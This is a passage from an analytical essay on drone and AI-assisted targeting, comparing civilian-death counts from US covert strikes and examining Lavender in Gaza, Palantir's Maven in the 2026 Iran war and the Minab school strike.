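In the earlier invented case, only one proposal in ten was wrong, and a reviewer who caught 90% of errors did well. The same reviewer working from this list would approve nine innocent people for every courier. If each phone took an analyst one working day, 20 analysts would need about a year to check the list, and they would have to be right about almost every innocent person on it.

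They would also need evidence other than the phone's travel records, which would show the same journeys that produced the high score. Someone would have to listen to the calls, ask an informant or watch the person. Even another government file might not help. An analyst who looked Zaidan up on the watch list would have found a label that seemed to confirm the score, even though his job was the better clue.

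### What each side can claim

The argument that people still decided is the stronger one for signature strikes. People chose which behaviours counted, watched the video and gave the orders. According to Reprieve, an ambassador objected at Datta Khel and a station chief overruled him. Attacking an unnamed enemy is also not new. Jennifer Daskal, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, told ProPublica that soldiers in a traditional war need only reasonable grounds to think a target belongs to the enemy force. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, told NBC that soldiers under fire make such judgements all the time, though a drone crew is not under fire and can usually wait.

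But this defence makes the people in the chain look worse. If they were using their own judgement throughout, they mistook one brother for another at a funeral and missed two hostages in a compound. Having a person interpret the evidence is then a weaker safeguard than defenders of AI targeting software tend to suggest.

Critics can use signature strikes to show that officials had grown used to killing people for resembling militants, but not that a machine had become the one acting. People applying a rule such as "male between 20 and 40" have little left to decide, so once officials accept the rule, having software apply it is a smaller step. *Deadly Algorithms* is therefore partly right, although its description of signature strikes as "recently terminated" was premature if it predates the 2015 strike.

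SKYNET is stronger evidence for the critics, because no human team could have compared 55 million phones on 80 measures. By 2012 the NSA could use the program to draw up a list of suspects from a whole population. Just Security argues that if officials had taken targets from such a program uncritically, the legal concerns would have been nearly the same as with an autonomous weapon, even with a person in the loop. It also raises a subtler concern, that agencies spend heavily on finding suspects and far less on confirming who is a civilian, so doubts arise at many stages and no one person has to resolve them.

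Whether SKYNET took over any part of a decision to kill depends on facts that remain secret. The important ones are how many of its leads ended up in target files, what other evidence analysts found for those leads, and how many leads they rejected.

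## What the records of covert strikes show about accuracy, deaths and effects

Brennan argued that a drone crew can watch and wait, and so spare bystanders whom another weapon might have killed. In June 2011 he said there had not been "a single collateral death" in ten months. Those months included the attack on the gathering at Datta Khel, where villagers said 38 civilians died. Checking such claims requires a count of the dead, but for years the government, which had the best information, did not publish one.

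### The counts side by side

The first official total came in July 2016. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers the period from Obama's inauguration in January 2009 to the end of 2015, and excludes Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It lists 473 strikes, which killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. That is 0.14 to 0.25 non-combatant deaths per strike, or about one for every four to seven strikes. The summary gives no dates or places and does not separate the CIA's strikes from the military's. According to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016), the data also cover attacks by crewed aircraft and raids by special forces.

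Three outside groups, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, New America and the Long War Journal, kept their own counts, mostly from news reports. The Bureau, a British newsroom, tried to record every reported CIA strike in Pakistan, and Serle gives its figure for the period that the government chose. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) gives New America's yearly figures, and New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) gives its later total of strikes in Pakistan. E-International Relations and an encyclopaedia article, *American drone strikes in Pakistan*, give civilian totals from the Long War Journal, a site that follows jihadist groups. The encyclopaedia article also gives New America's total for Pakistan.

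| Who counted | Where | Years | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria | 2009–2015 | 473 | 64–116 | 0.14–0.25 |
| Bureau | Same scope | 2009–2015 | Not given | 380–801 | Not given |
| New America | Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia | 2009–2015 | 486 | 216–254 | 0.44–0.52 |
| Long War Journal | Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia | 2009–2016 | Not given | 212 | Not given |
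| Bureau | Pakistan | 2004–November 2015 | 421 | 423–965 | 1.0–2.3 |
| New America | Pakistan | 2004–2018 | About 414 | 245–303 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Long War Journal | Pakistan | To 2018 | Not given | 158 | Not given |

Only the first four rows are close enough in scope to compare. In those rows, the Bureau's lowest figure is about six times the government's lowest, and even the Long War Journal's figure is nearly twice the government's highest. The Pakistan rows look worse partly because they include the Bush years, for which the Bureau recorded 174 civilian deaths in 58 strikes, or three per strike.

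### Why the counts differ

Most of the strikes hit places that outside reporters could not enter. The Long War Journal warns in *US airstrikes in the Long War* that militants controlled these areas and that its own numbers are estimates. A local reporter might phone a Pakistani official, who would say anonymously how many "militants" had died. Several newspapers would then print the figure. Each group counting deaths decided which newspapers to use and whether to revisit its count when the reports changed.

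These choices had a large effect. Grut and Shah (2012), in *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, reviewed the news reports that the three groups had cited for strikes in Pakistan in 2011 and found reports of 72 to 155 civilian deaths, with 52 of the dead identified by name. From much the same material, the Bureau had counted 68 to 157, the Long War Journal 30 and New America 3 to 9. The Bureau used more sources, including some outside the press, while the other two sometimes failed to update their figures after later reports. By 2016 New America had raised its figure for 2011 to between 49 and 63. The Bureau, in contrast, lowered its count. *A picture of war* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2012) gives at least 474 civilian deaths by September 2012, but three years and dozens of strikes later the Bureau's minimum was 423.

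A few investigators reached the strike sites. The Bureau and The Sunday Times interviewed villagers and found that 12 strikes had killed 57 civilians. The Associated Press looked at ten strikes and counted 56 civilians and 138 militants, so about 29% of the dead were civilians. On-site reporting is better evidence than a body count given by telephone, but reporters are more likely to investigate strikes that killed many people, so the percentage probably does not hold for the whole campaign. Civilian counts can also be too high. Lawfare notes that al-Qaeda and the Taliban exploited inflated civilian tolls and denied the deaths of their own commanders.

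The government says its figures are better because it has intelligence that outsiders lack. That intelligence helps in counting the dead, but less in identifying them. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, a study from the US Marine Corps' university, points out that a force that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will report that person's death as a fighter's.

The sharpest dispute is over how to count men of fighting age. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the administration counted every such man in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent. The White House eventually disavowed this. A footnote to the 2016 release also denies it, and ODNI says its range for non-combatant deaths includes people whom it had too little evidence to call combatants. But the denial does not specify how much evidence was enough. In the leaked records that NBC reviewed, about 150 of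 some 600 dead were "other militants" whose group the CIA could not name. That exceeds 116, the top of ODNI's range, which covers seven years and several countries. Unless reviewers later learned more about these men, ODNI must have treated many of them as combatants on thin evidence.

Outside groups face the same problem with people whom no one has identified. New America counted at least 258 civilians and 198 "unknown" people killed in Pakistan up to 2013. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* adds the two together to get 456, because the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian when in doubt, and notes that this is close to the Pakistani government's figure of 400 confirmed and 200 probable civilian deaths. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* objects that the presumption is a rule for soldiers deciding whether to fire and shouldn't be used to count deaths, since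 it is very unlikely that all 198 were civilians. The objection is right, but if half of them were, New America's minimum would still be 357, well above anything officials suggested at the time.

Serle observes that the government and the Bureau nearly agree on how many people died, at least 2,436 against at least 2,753. The Bureau counts 317 more deaths in all and 316 more civilian deaths, so without the civilians the two minimums are almost identical, at 2,372 and 2,373. Some of that match must be luck, because minimum estimates do not subtract neatly, but it fits the possibility that the government left some strikes or victims out altogether, rather than only labelling civilians as combatants. Woods (2016), who founded the Bureau's drone project, thinks the government left out two of the worst cases: the Datta Khel dead, at least 35 by his count, and 41 civilians whom an American cruise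 missile killed in Yemen in December 2009. Together they come to 76, which is more than the government's lower figure for civilian deaths over the whole seven years, but less than its upper one.

### The end of the official tallies

On the day of the release, Obama also issued an executive order that required a public tally every year, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The next tally, ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017), listed 53 strikes. In *U.S. counterterrorism airstrikes away from combat zones killed just one civilian*, Savage (2017) reported that the tally included one civilian death and warned that such figures might not appear again. Just Security noted, in a debate on the tally, that ODNI found no conflict between its own assessments for 2016 and credible outside reports. This makes the 2016 figures,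 the last that the government published, the most believable.

The Trump administration let the next deadline pass and in March 2019 revoked the order's reporting requirement. Congress had already required the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in military operations, but that law does not cover the CIA. The public tallies do not seem to have resumed under Biden, whose rules required reports to the White House, or since Trump returned to office. Purkiss, a reporter at the Bureau, saw officials becoming less open even before Trump revoked the requirement, when the monthly reports on air strikes in Afghanistan stopped in late 2017.

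The loss was limited, because the tallies had never listed individual strikes, so nobody could check them against a particular village. The government had also not acknowledged most of its strikes. In Axios' *U.S. acknowledges 20% of strikes outside active battlefields* (2017), the Pentagon responds that it cannot confirm a percentage that mixes its own strikes "with others". Outsiders now rely on the same groups as before 2016. For instance, New America's *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) reports 126 operations in Somalia in 2025. There is no official figure to compare with the recent reports from Yemen.

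### The same drones, fewer deaths

Averages over many years hide the most useful fact in the record, which is how much the death rate changed. New America's figures for Pakistan under Obama, with the midpoint of each range used for the rate, are:

| Year | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54 | 57–67 | 1.15 |
| 2010 | 100 | 14–19 | 0.17 |
| 2011 | 72 | 49–63 | 0.78 |
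| 2012 | 48 | 4–5 | 0.09 |
| 2013 | 26 | 3–5 | 0.15 |
| 2014 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

The Bureau, whose totals are the highest, also found that civilian deaths fell. It recorded only three in Pakistan between the end of 2012 and July 2016. Crews could watch for hours in both 2009 and 2014, so the ability to watch cannot explain the fall. People must have changed how they used it.

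One possible cause of the fall in civilian deaths is the rule that required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. *Double Standards* (2021) tested it with a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden change in a trend when a rule takes effect. The study found a sudden drop about two years before Obama announced the policy in May 2013, and officials who had applied the standard confirmed in interviews that they had started before the announcement. It estimates that the rule led to 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, or two fewer per strike.

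The timing is plausible, but the size of the estimated fall is hard to believe. Twelve deaths a month is 144 a year, and New America's highest count for Pakistan in any of these years is 67. Only the upper end of the Bureau's range for 2011, 157, is large enough for such a fall. A design of this kind measures the jump at the cutoff, so a single month with very many deaths just before it can inflate the estimate, and the Datta Khel strike of March 2011 happened at about the right time. Stricter rules probably did save lives, but they came together with a smaller campaign and shorter target lists, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

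The two deaths in 2015 were those of the hostages Weinstein and Lo Porto. Obama said afterwards that the United States had watched the building for "hundreds of hours". Woods adds that more than 60% of the CIA's strikes in Pakistan hit houses or compounds, at a time when international forces in Afghanistan, to protect civilians, had mostly stopped bombing buildings. Filming a building for longer does not reveal people who stay inside, so an agency that wants to spare them has to find out about them some other way or not strike the building.

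### Whether crewed aircraft did better

Obama defended drones in April 2016 by saying that they killed civilians at a far lower rate than conventional war. In the same month, Zenko and Wolf reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?* They compared drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia with the mainly crewed air war against Islamic State and with air strikes in Afghanistan, and found that a drone strike was roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian. They suspected that the missiles were hitting their targets but that the crews had aimed at the wrong people.

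An article in E-International Relations criticized the comparison. Zenko and Wolf had divided deaths by the number of bombs and missiles in Iraq and Syria, but by the number of strikes elsewhere. Because the 12,896 strikes in Iraq and Syria used 44,402 bombs and missiles, this choice alone reduced the death rate for crewed aircraft to less than a third of the per-strike figure. For crewed aircraft only, they had also averaged an outside count of deaths with the much lower official one. They had also compared seven years of drone strikes, including the deadly early ones, with less than two years of bombing in Iraq and Syria.

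The result reverses when the comparison measures both campaigns per strike, uses outside counts for both and covers only 2014 to 2016. The mainly crewed campaign killed at least 0.099 civilians per strike and the mainly drone campaign 0.067, about a third less. But the drone figure is based on fewer than nine deaths in 130 strikes. A single attack that killed 38 people, the toll villagers gave for Datta Khel, would have raised it to about 0.36. If the comparison uses all the drone strikes from 2009 to 2015, New America's lowest count gives 0.44 civilian deaths per strike, more than four times the crewed rate.

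In November 2016, Zenko's *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes* repeated the comparison using only official figures. It found 0.19 civilian deaths per strike outside the war zones and about 0.01 in Iraq and Syria, a ratio of 20. This version counts strikes in both cases, but it depends on the military's claim to have killed only 119 civilians in more than 12,000 strikes, which Zenko called unbelievable. Earlier that year, the independent count for Iraq and Syria had been 34 times the official one, while for the covert strikes it was two to six times the official one. Using official data for both therefore makes the crewed aircraft look much safer than they were.

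Comparisons of drones with crewed aircraft cannot fully correct for differences between the wars in which they were used. Crewed aircraft in Iraq and Syria often bombed front lines and fortified positions, where few civilians remained, while drones in Pakistan targeted individuals who lived among families. Some of the worst figures attributed to drones also come from other weapons, such as the cruise missile used in Yemen. The government's totals do not separate crewed from uncrewed attacks, which CSIS's *The New White House Drone Report* criticizes, so people outside the government cannot separate them either.

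Afghanistan allows a fairer comparison of drones and crewed aircraft, because both fought in the same war. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the military research institute CNA, studied classified records for 2010 and 2011 and found that drone engagements were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by crewed aircraft. Only a summary is public, and the drones may have had harder missions. In 2015, drones carried out two thirds of US strikes in Afghanistan but caused less than a third of the civilian deaths, according to E-International Relations. But that year a crewed gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. Without that attack, drones would probably have killed more civilians per strike than crewed aircraft.

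Lewis thought that harm to civilians depended less on the type of aircraft than on how forces trained and whether they learned from earlier mistakes, and the yearly figures for Pakistan agree with this. He also found that the campaign in Pakistan harmed civilians more often than the military's drones in Afghanistan did. Just Security replied that his average hid the near disappearance of civilian deaths in Pakistan in 2013, a year in which civilian deaths from the military's drones in Afghanistan reportedly rose steeply. Both Obama's claim and the claim of thirty times fail these checks. People can use drones with great care, but the records do not show that flying them from a distance makes people careful.

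### What eight hours of video did not show

In August 2012 a cleric in Yemen, Salem bin Ali Jaber, preached against al-Qaeda. Two days later three strangers came to his village after dark and asked to talk to him. He brought his cousin, a policeman, for protection, and missiles killed all five men while they stood arguing. Someone watching from above would have seen five men meeting at night, but not which side of the argument each man was on.

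The best-documented case of this kind was a military strike, not a CIA one. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence pointed to another attack that might involve a white Toyota. Drone crews and analysts had followed the car for about eight hours before the strike. They saw the driver stop at a building they linked to Islamic State, and saw men load heavy containers that they took for explosives.

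The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The building was its office, and the containers held water that he was taking home. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times traced Ahmadi's day through security cameras and interviews with his colleagues.

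An Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no breach of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but the people watching live had missed it. The public accounts do not suggest that software chose the car.

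The crew had eight hours before the strike in Kabul, and the mistake grew in that time. The analysts had already decided what the car was, so each stop Ahmadi made looked like another part of the plot. Arkin described the same tendency in the crew of the Vincennes and attributed it to stress. The people watching the screens during the Kabul strike were also under pressure, though nobody in the car could have hurt them. Defenders can fairly say that the strike was a rushed decision under the threat of another bombing, unlike the patient watching that Brennan described.

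### Effects on militant violence

Defenders also claimed that the strikes worked. This is hard to test because the CIA struck most where militants were most active. A simple comparison would therefore find more violence in areas with more strikes, regardless of which caused the other.

*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) compares weeks with and without strikes within each district of the tribal areas from 2007 to 2011. In weeks with strikes, militant attacks were fewer and less deadly, and militants killed fewer tribal elders. The study could not test whether the strikes brought in recruits, because that effect would show up later and perhaps elsewhere. The drop in attacks may also mean only that militants lay low for a week.

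Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the whole programme rather than single strikes. They estimate that it reduced insurgent attacks in the affected area by 9 to 13 a month, from about 21 a month in the year before. The missiles killed too few men to explain such a drop. Mir and Moore think fear of surveillance caused much of it by making militants move about less, avoid their phones and suspect one another of informing.

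Killing leaders may have led their groups to carry out more attacks. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2021) compared groups' attacks after strikes that killed the targeted leader with their attacks after strikes that missed. Whether a strike kills its target is partly a matter of chance, so the two sets of groups should be similar in other ways. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss, with increases of 48% to 70% in three of the following six months. Rigterink attributes this to new leaders having less control over their men.

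These results are compatible because Rigterink compares one outcome of a strike with another and does not estimate what would have happened without drones. If all three studies are right, the CIA gained more from the threat of drones spotting militants than from killing the people on its list, though officials spent their time on the list. All three studies cover one region over a few years, and none can show whether Americans were safer.

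### Living under the drones

The surveillance that kept militants off their phones also affected everyone else. *Living Under Drones*, a September 2012 report by the law clinics of Stanford and New York University, describes the effects, drawing on more than 130 interviews with victims, witnesses and experts. Its summary, reposted by Malik (2012), mentions detailed accounts of three strikes, including one at Datta Khel. People in North Waziristan told the researchers that drones circled day and night and that nobody could know when one would fire. Some kept their children out of school, and others avoided funerals and community meetings. Neighbours and medical workers held back from rescuing the wounded because second missiles had hit people who ran to help after the first.

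Some of this fear was reasonable even for someone with no ties to militants. A man who did not know which behaviour the analysts looked for could not be sure of avoiding it, and avoiding all gatherings meant giving up the jirga, where the tribes settled disputes. Most of the debate uses deaths per strike as its measure, which leaves out this harm. A drone that watches a village for a month without firing adds no deaths to the count, and by the defenders' argument it is even a sign of restraint.

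The interviews cannot show how common these experiences were. The researchers could not work freely inside Waziristan, a Pakistani charity that represented victims helped arrange many of the meetings, and Reprieve had first proposed the project. For *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, Shah (2018) interviewed 167 people from North Waziristan, also not a random sample, and found little sign that strikes had driven men to join militant groups. His subjects tended to blame the militants for their troubles. Shah's findings weaken the claim that strikes created more enemies than they killed, but not the accounts of fear, since people can dread the drones and also hate the Taliban.

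## Whether human approval still controls AI-assisted strikes: Gaza and Iran

In the CIA's drone campaign, people drew up the target lists, watched the video and made the mistakes. In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran in 2026, armed forces also used software to help produce the lists. The Israeli and American militaries both say that people still made the decisions. Whether their approval controlled the strikes depends on what information they could see and whether they had time to act on it.

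### What Maven does

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The first version only searched footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The footage came from remotely piloted drones, but the software did not fly them or release their weapons.

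US forces in Iran used a much larger product, the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It combines more than 150 streams of data into one picture for commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. These include satellite images, radar and reports from human sources, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Staff can also plan a strike in Maven.

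A user can ask Maven for targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have it rank them by strategic importance. Maven can also suggest munitions and calculate how much fuel the mission needs. Since late 2024 it has included Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents, and writes that such models are far from being able to make targeting decisions.

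Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "suggesting a target", which covers two different tasks. If a planner asks for every naval base in southern Iran, software can search records that analysts have already labelled. To find a missile launcher that moved last night, it has to classify a shape in new imagery as a launcher or something else. Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. With a fixed site, people supply the label, and if the label is wrong, a search that works correctly will still return the wrong building.

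Analysts gather the intelligence and label the sites before the data reach Maven, and lawyers, commanders and launch crews act on its output. But Maven has taken over some of the staff work in between. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of this in several minutes. The US targeting manual requires someone to explain at this stage what an attack would achieve.

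Commentators often say that Maven is right 60% of the time and people 84%. The figures appear to come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had compared how well soldiers and Maven's software recognised objects such as tanks in imagery. They measure performance on that one task, with software that is now more than two years old. They do not measure the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, in Iran or anywhere else.

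### Lavender and the 20-second review

Israel's two best-known systems are Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, and Lavender, which proposes people. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 10% were wrong, and gone ahead with using the system. An officer then spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to make sure that the target was a man.

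The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. Later reporting disputed the claim that reviews took only seconds. The six officers described the practice firsthand, but they were anonymous and may have worked in atypical units. The army has an obvious interest in denying it. The army has not published records of how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected, which would settle the matter.

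If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. An officer who checked only the target's sex would catch the women Lavender had listed by mistake but approve every man, including those who were not militants. Like the hypothetical reviewer who caught 5% of errors, he would hardly change the outcome.

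At five minutes a name, reviewing the list would have taken about 3,080 hours, which 20 officers could have managed in 13 shifts. As with SKYNET's list, the extra time would have helped only if the officers spent it on evidence other than the data behind the score. The dispute about how many seconds they spent on each name therefore leaves out what they looked at.

The 10% error rate also sounds better than it is. According to +972, Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza, a population of about 2.3 million. If it wrongly listed 3,700 of them, its false-alarm rate was about 0.16%, almost the same as the 0.18% that the NSA reported for an early version of SKYNET. Lavender's list could still be 90% correct, while SKYNET's would be almost entirely innocent people, because militants were far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan.

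That percentage also depends on who counts as a militant. One of the officers told +972 that the number of names kept changing as the army changed its threshold. Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and that it often bombed these militants at home. The army says it assesses proportionality for each target. If the officers are right, these strikes would have killed militants' families even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone, because commanders had accepted those deaths in advance.

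Israel used a newer AI platform against Iran's leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). The Israeli military says it killed more than 250 senior officials in the first month of the war, in addition to the supreme leader. These strikes resemble the CIA's personality strikes more than the strikes based on Lavender, because a country's senior officials are mostly known by name and people could choose whom to hunt before any software searched for them. If +972 is right, the military used Lavender to help decide who was a target.

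### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children.

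The school building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. By 2018 at the latest, anyone with a recent image could have seen what looked like a playground.

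American records still listed the building as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, gave it a military code when it passed the data to Central Command, the US headquarters that ran the war. At least one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and written a note about them, but in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the main targeting database, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the record.

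The database, called MIDB, was a known problem. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's summary of an earlier Los Angeles Times story. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and Congress's auditors criticised the system in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, before Maven existed, some of the target data US forces used were 10 or 20 years old.

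In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old label, along with other potential targets, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Analysts had been updating the old records but could not finish in time. They began with mobile and more threatening sites, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays a CNN report. That order made some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but it left the Minab record out of date, though the building's use had changed about ten years earlier.

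Several checks remained, and each of them failed or did not take place:

- **The warnings.** The targeting databases carried alerts that some records were badly out of date. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school, as Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports. Two of his sources said they did so for "expediency".
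- **The software.** Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was unclear why they expected this.
- **The civilian-harm team.** After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Biden administration had built up staff whose job was to map where civilians were and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team looked at the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them.
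- **Target vetting.** An optional procedure exists for testing the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone started it.

Probably no one was watching the target just before the strike either. A Tomahawk flies to a location that planners set in advance, and the people who launch it do not normally watch the target as a drone crew does, so the earlier checks have to catch any mistake. A drone crew might have seen children in the yard and held its fire, though the crew in Kabul did not notice the child on its own video.

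### What the inquiries have produced

Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from unnamed officials. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon announced an investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. According to Cohen, the findings went to Central Command in April and stayed there.

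Cohen's sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". The official may be right, but that does not explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews while US forces were still attacking Iran. Other planners could have used them to avoid the same mistake.

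In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same week, President Trump said he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the November midterms, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). The same article says the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026.

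The officials who described the inquiry to the Los Angeles Times were directly involved in it, so they were better placed to know about it than most sources. But they also chose what to reveal. An official who disliked the staff cuts had a reason to stress them, and one who wanted to protect commanders had a reason to mention software. Satellite images support their account of the label's age, which makes that part more reliable. No independent evidence yet supports their claim that staff relied too much on Maven.

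### Whether people or software failed

Former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. By their account, the Minab base would have been on a list the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had reviewed, and analysts either missed the changes to the building or failed to record them. Fecteau, the Army officer who defends AI as an aid to commanders, also blamed outdated intelligence.

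They are right that the error started with people. People labelled the building, and someone noticed the change but recorded it in the wrong place. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. Software that compared recent satellite images with old ones might well have found the new fence and entrances. But reviewers usually ask for that comparison only if something already looks odd, and it is unclear whether anyone asked. The software in use took in the wrong label and recommended the site.

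A Palantir spokesperson replied that neither the data in Maven nor the job of spotting faulty intelligence was the company's responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract specifies.

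Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true. Maven may have done exactly what the Pentagon had bought, and that may not have included checking for old intelligence. If the staff thought it did, they had a reason to check less carefully themselves, which could leave nobody doing it properly. A program can therefore weaken human review without making an error. Failing to act because a machine gave no warning is a form of automation bias, which researchers have studied in experiments.

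Cohen's report complicates this account, because warnings did exist. If commanders saw an alert that a record was out of date and approved the strike anyway because they thought speed mattered more, human approval did control the outcome. Minab would then be a poor example of a machine taking over, and a worse failure by the people in charge. The two accounts may concern different people, with junior staff waiting for Maven to warn them while senior commanders ignored warnings from the databases. Commanders may also have seen so many alerts that a single one meant little to them, since much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old.

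It is hard to know whether the United States would have hit the school without Maven. The label would have been the same, and earlier reviews without Maven had failed to correct it. But planners working by hand would have needed more people or more time to prepare 1,000 targets, and one of those people might have looked at a recent photograph. They might also have prepared a shorter list for the first day and left Minab off it. Maven therefore probably contributed to the disaster by allowing a small staff to prepare a very large first day of strikes, but the administration decided to strike on that scale.

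On this evidence, software made less of the decision in Minab than it did in +972's account of Gaza. If that account is right, Lavender classified people as resembling militants, so a different program would have produced different names. A different program working from the same records in Minab would very likely have returned the same building.

A very accurate target list can still lead to catastrophe. If the school had been the only wrong target among the first 1,000, the list would have been 99.9% correct, and more than 150 people would still have died. Nobody outside the military knows how many other targets were wrong. United Nations investigators believe that the school strike and another American attack on the same day may have been war crimes. That question is separate from how the targets were chosen.

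### How many minutes each target could have had

The number of staff and the number of targets limit how long people can spend on each target. If P people each work a 12-hour shift on T targets, they have at most P × 720 ÷ T staff-minutes per target. The table uses the 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours and assumes that everyone worked one shift and did nothing else.

| Staff | People | Staff-minutes per target |
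|---|---|---|
| Central Command's civilian-harm team after the cuts | 1 | 0.72 (43 seconds) |
| The same team before the cuts | 10 | 7.2 |
| Army targeting team using Maven, 2022 | 20 | 14.4 |
| Army comparison figure for Iraq, 2003 | 2,000 | 1,440 (24 hours) |

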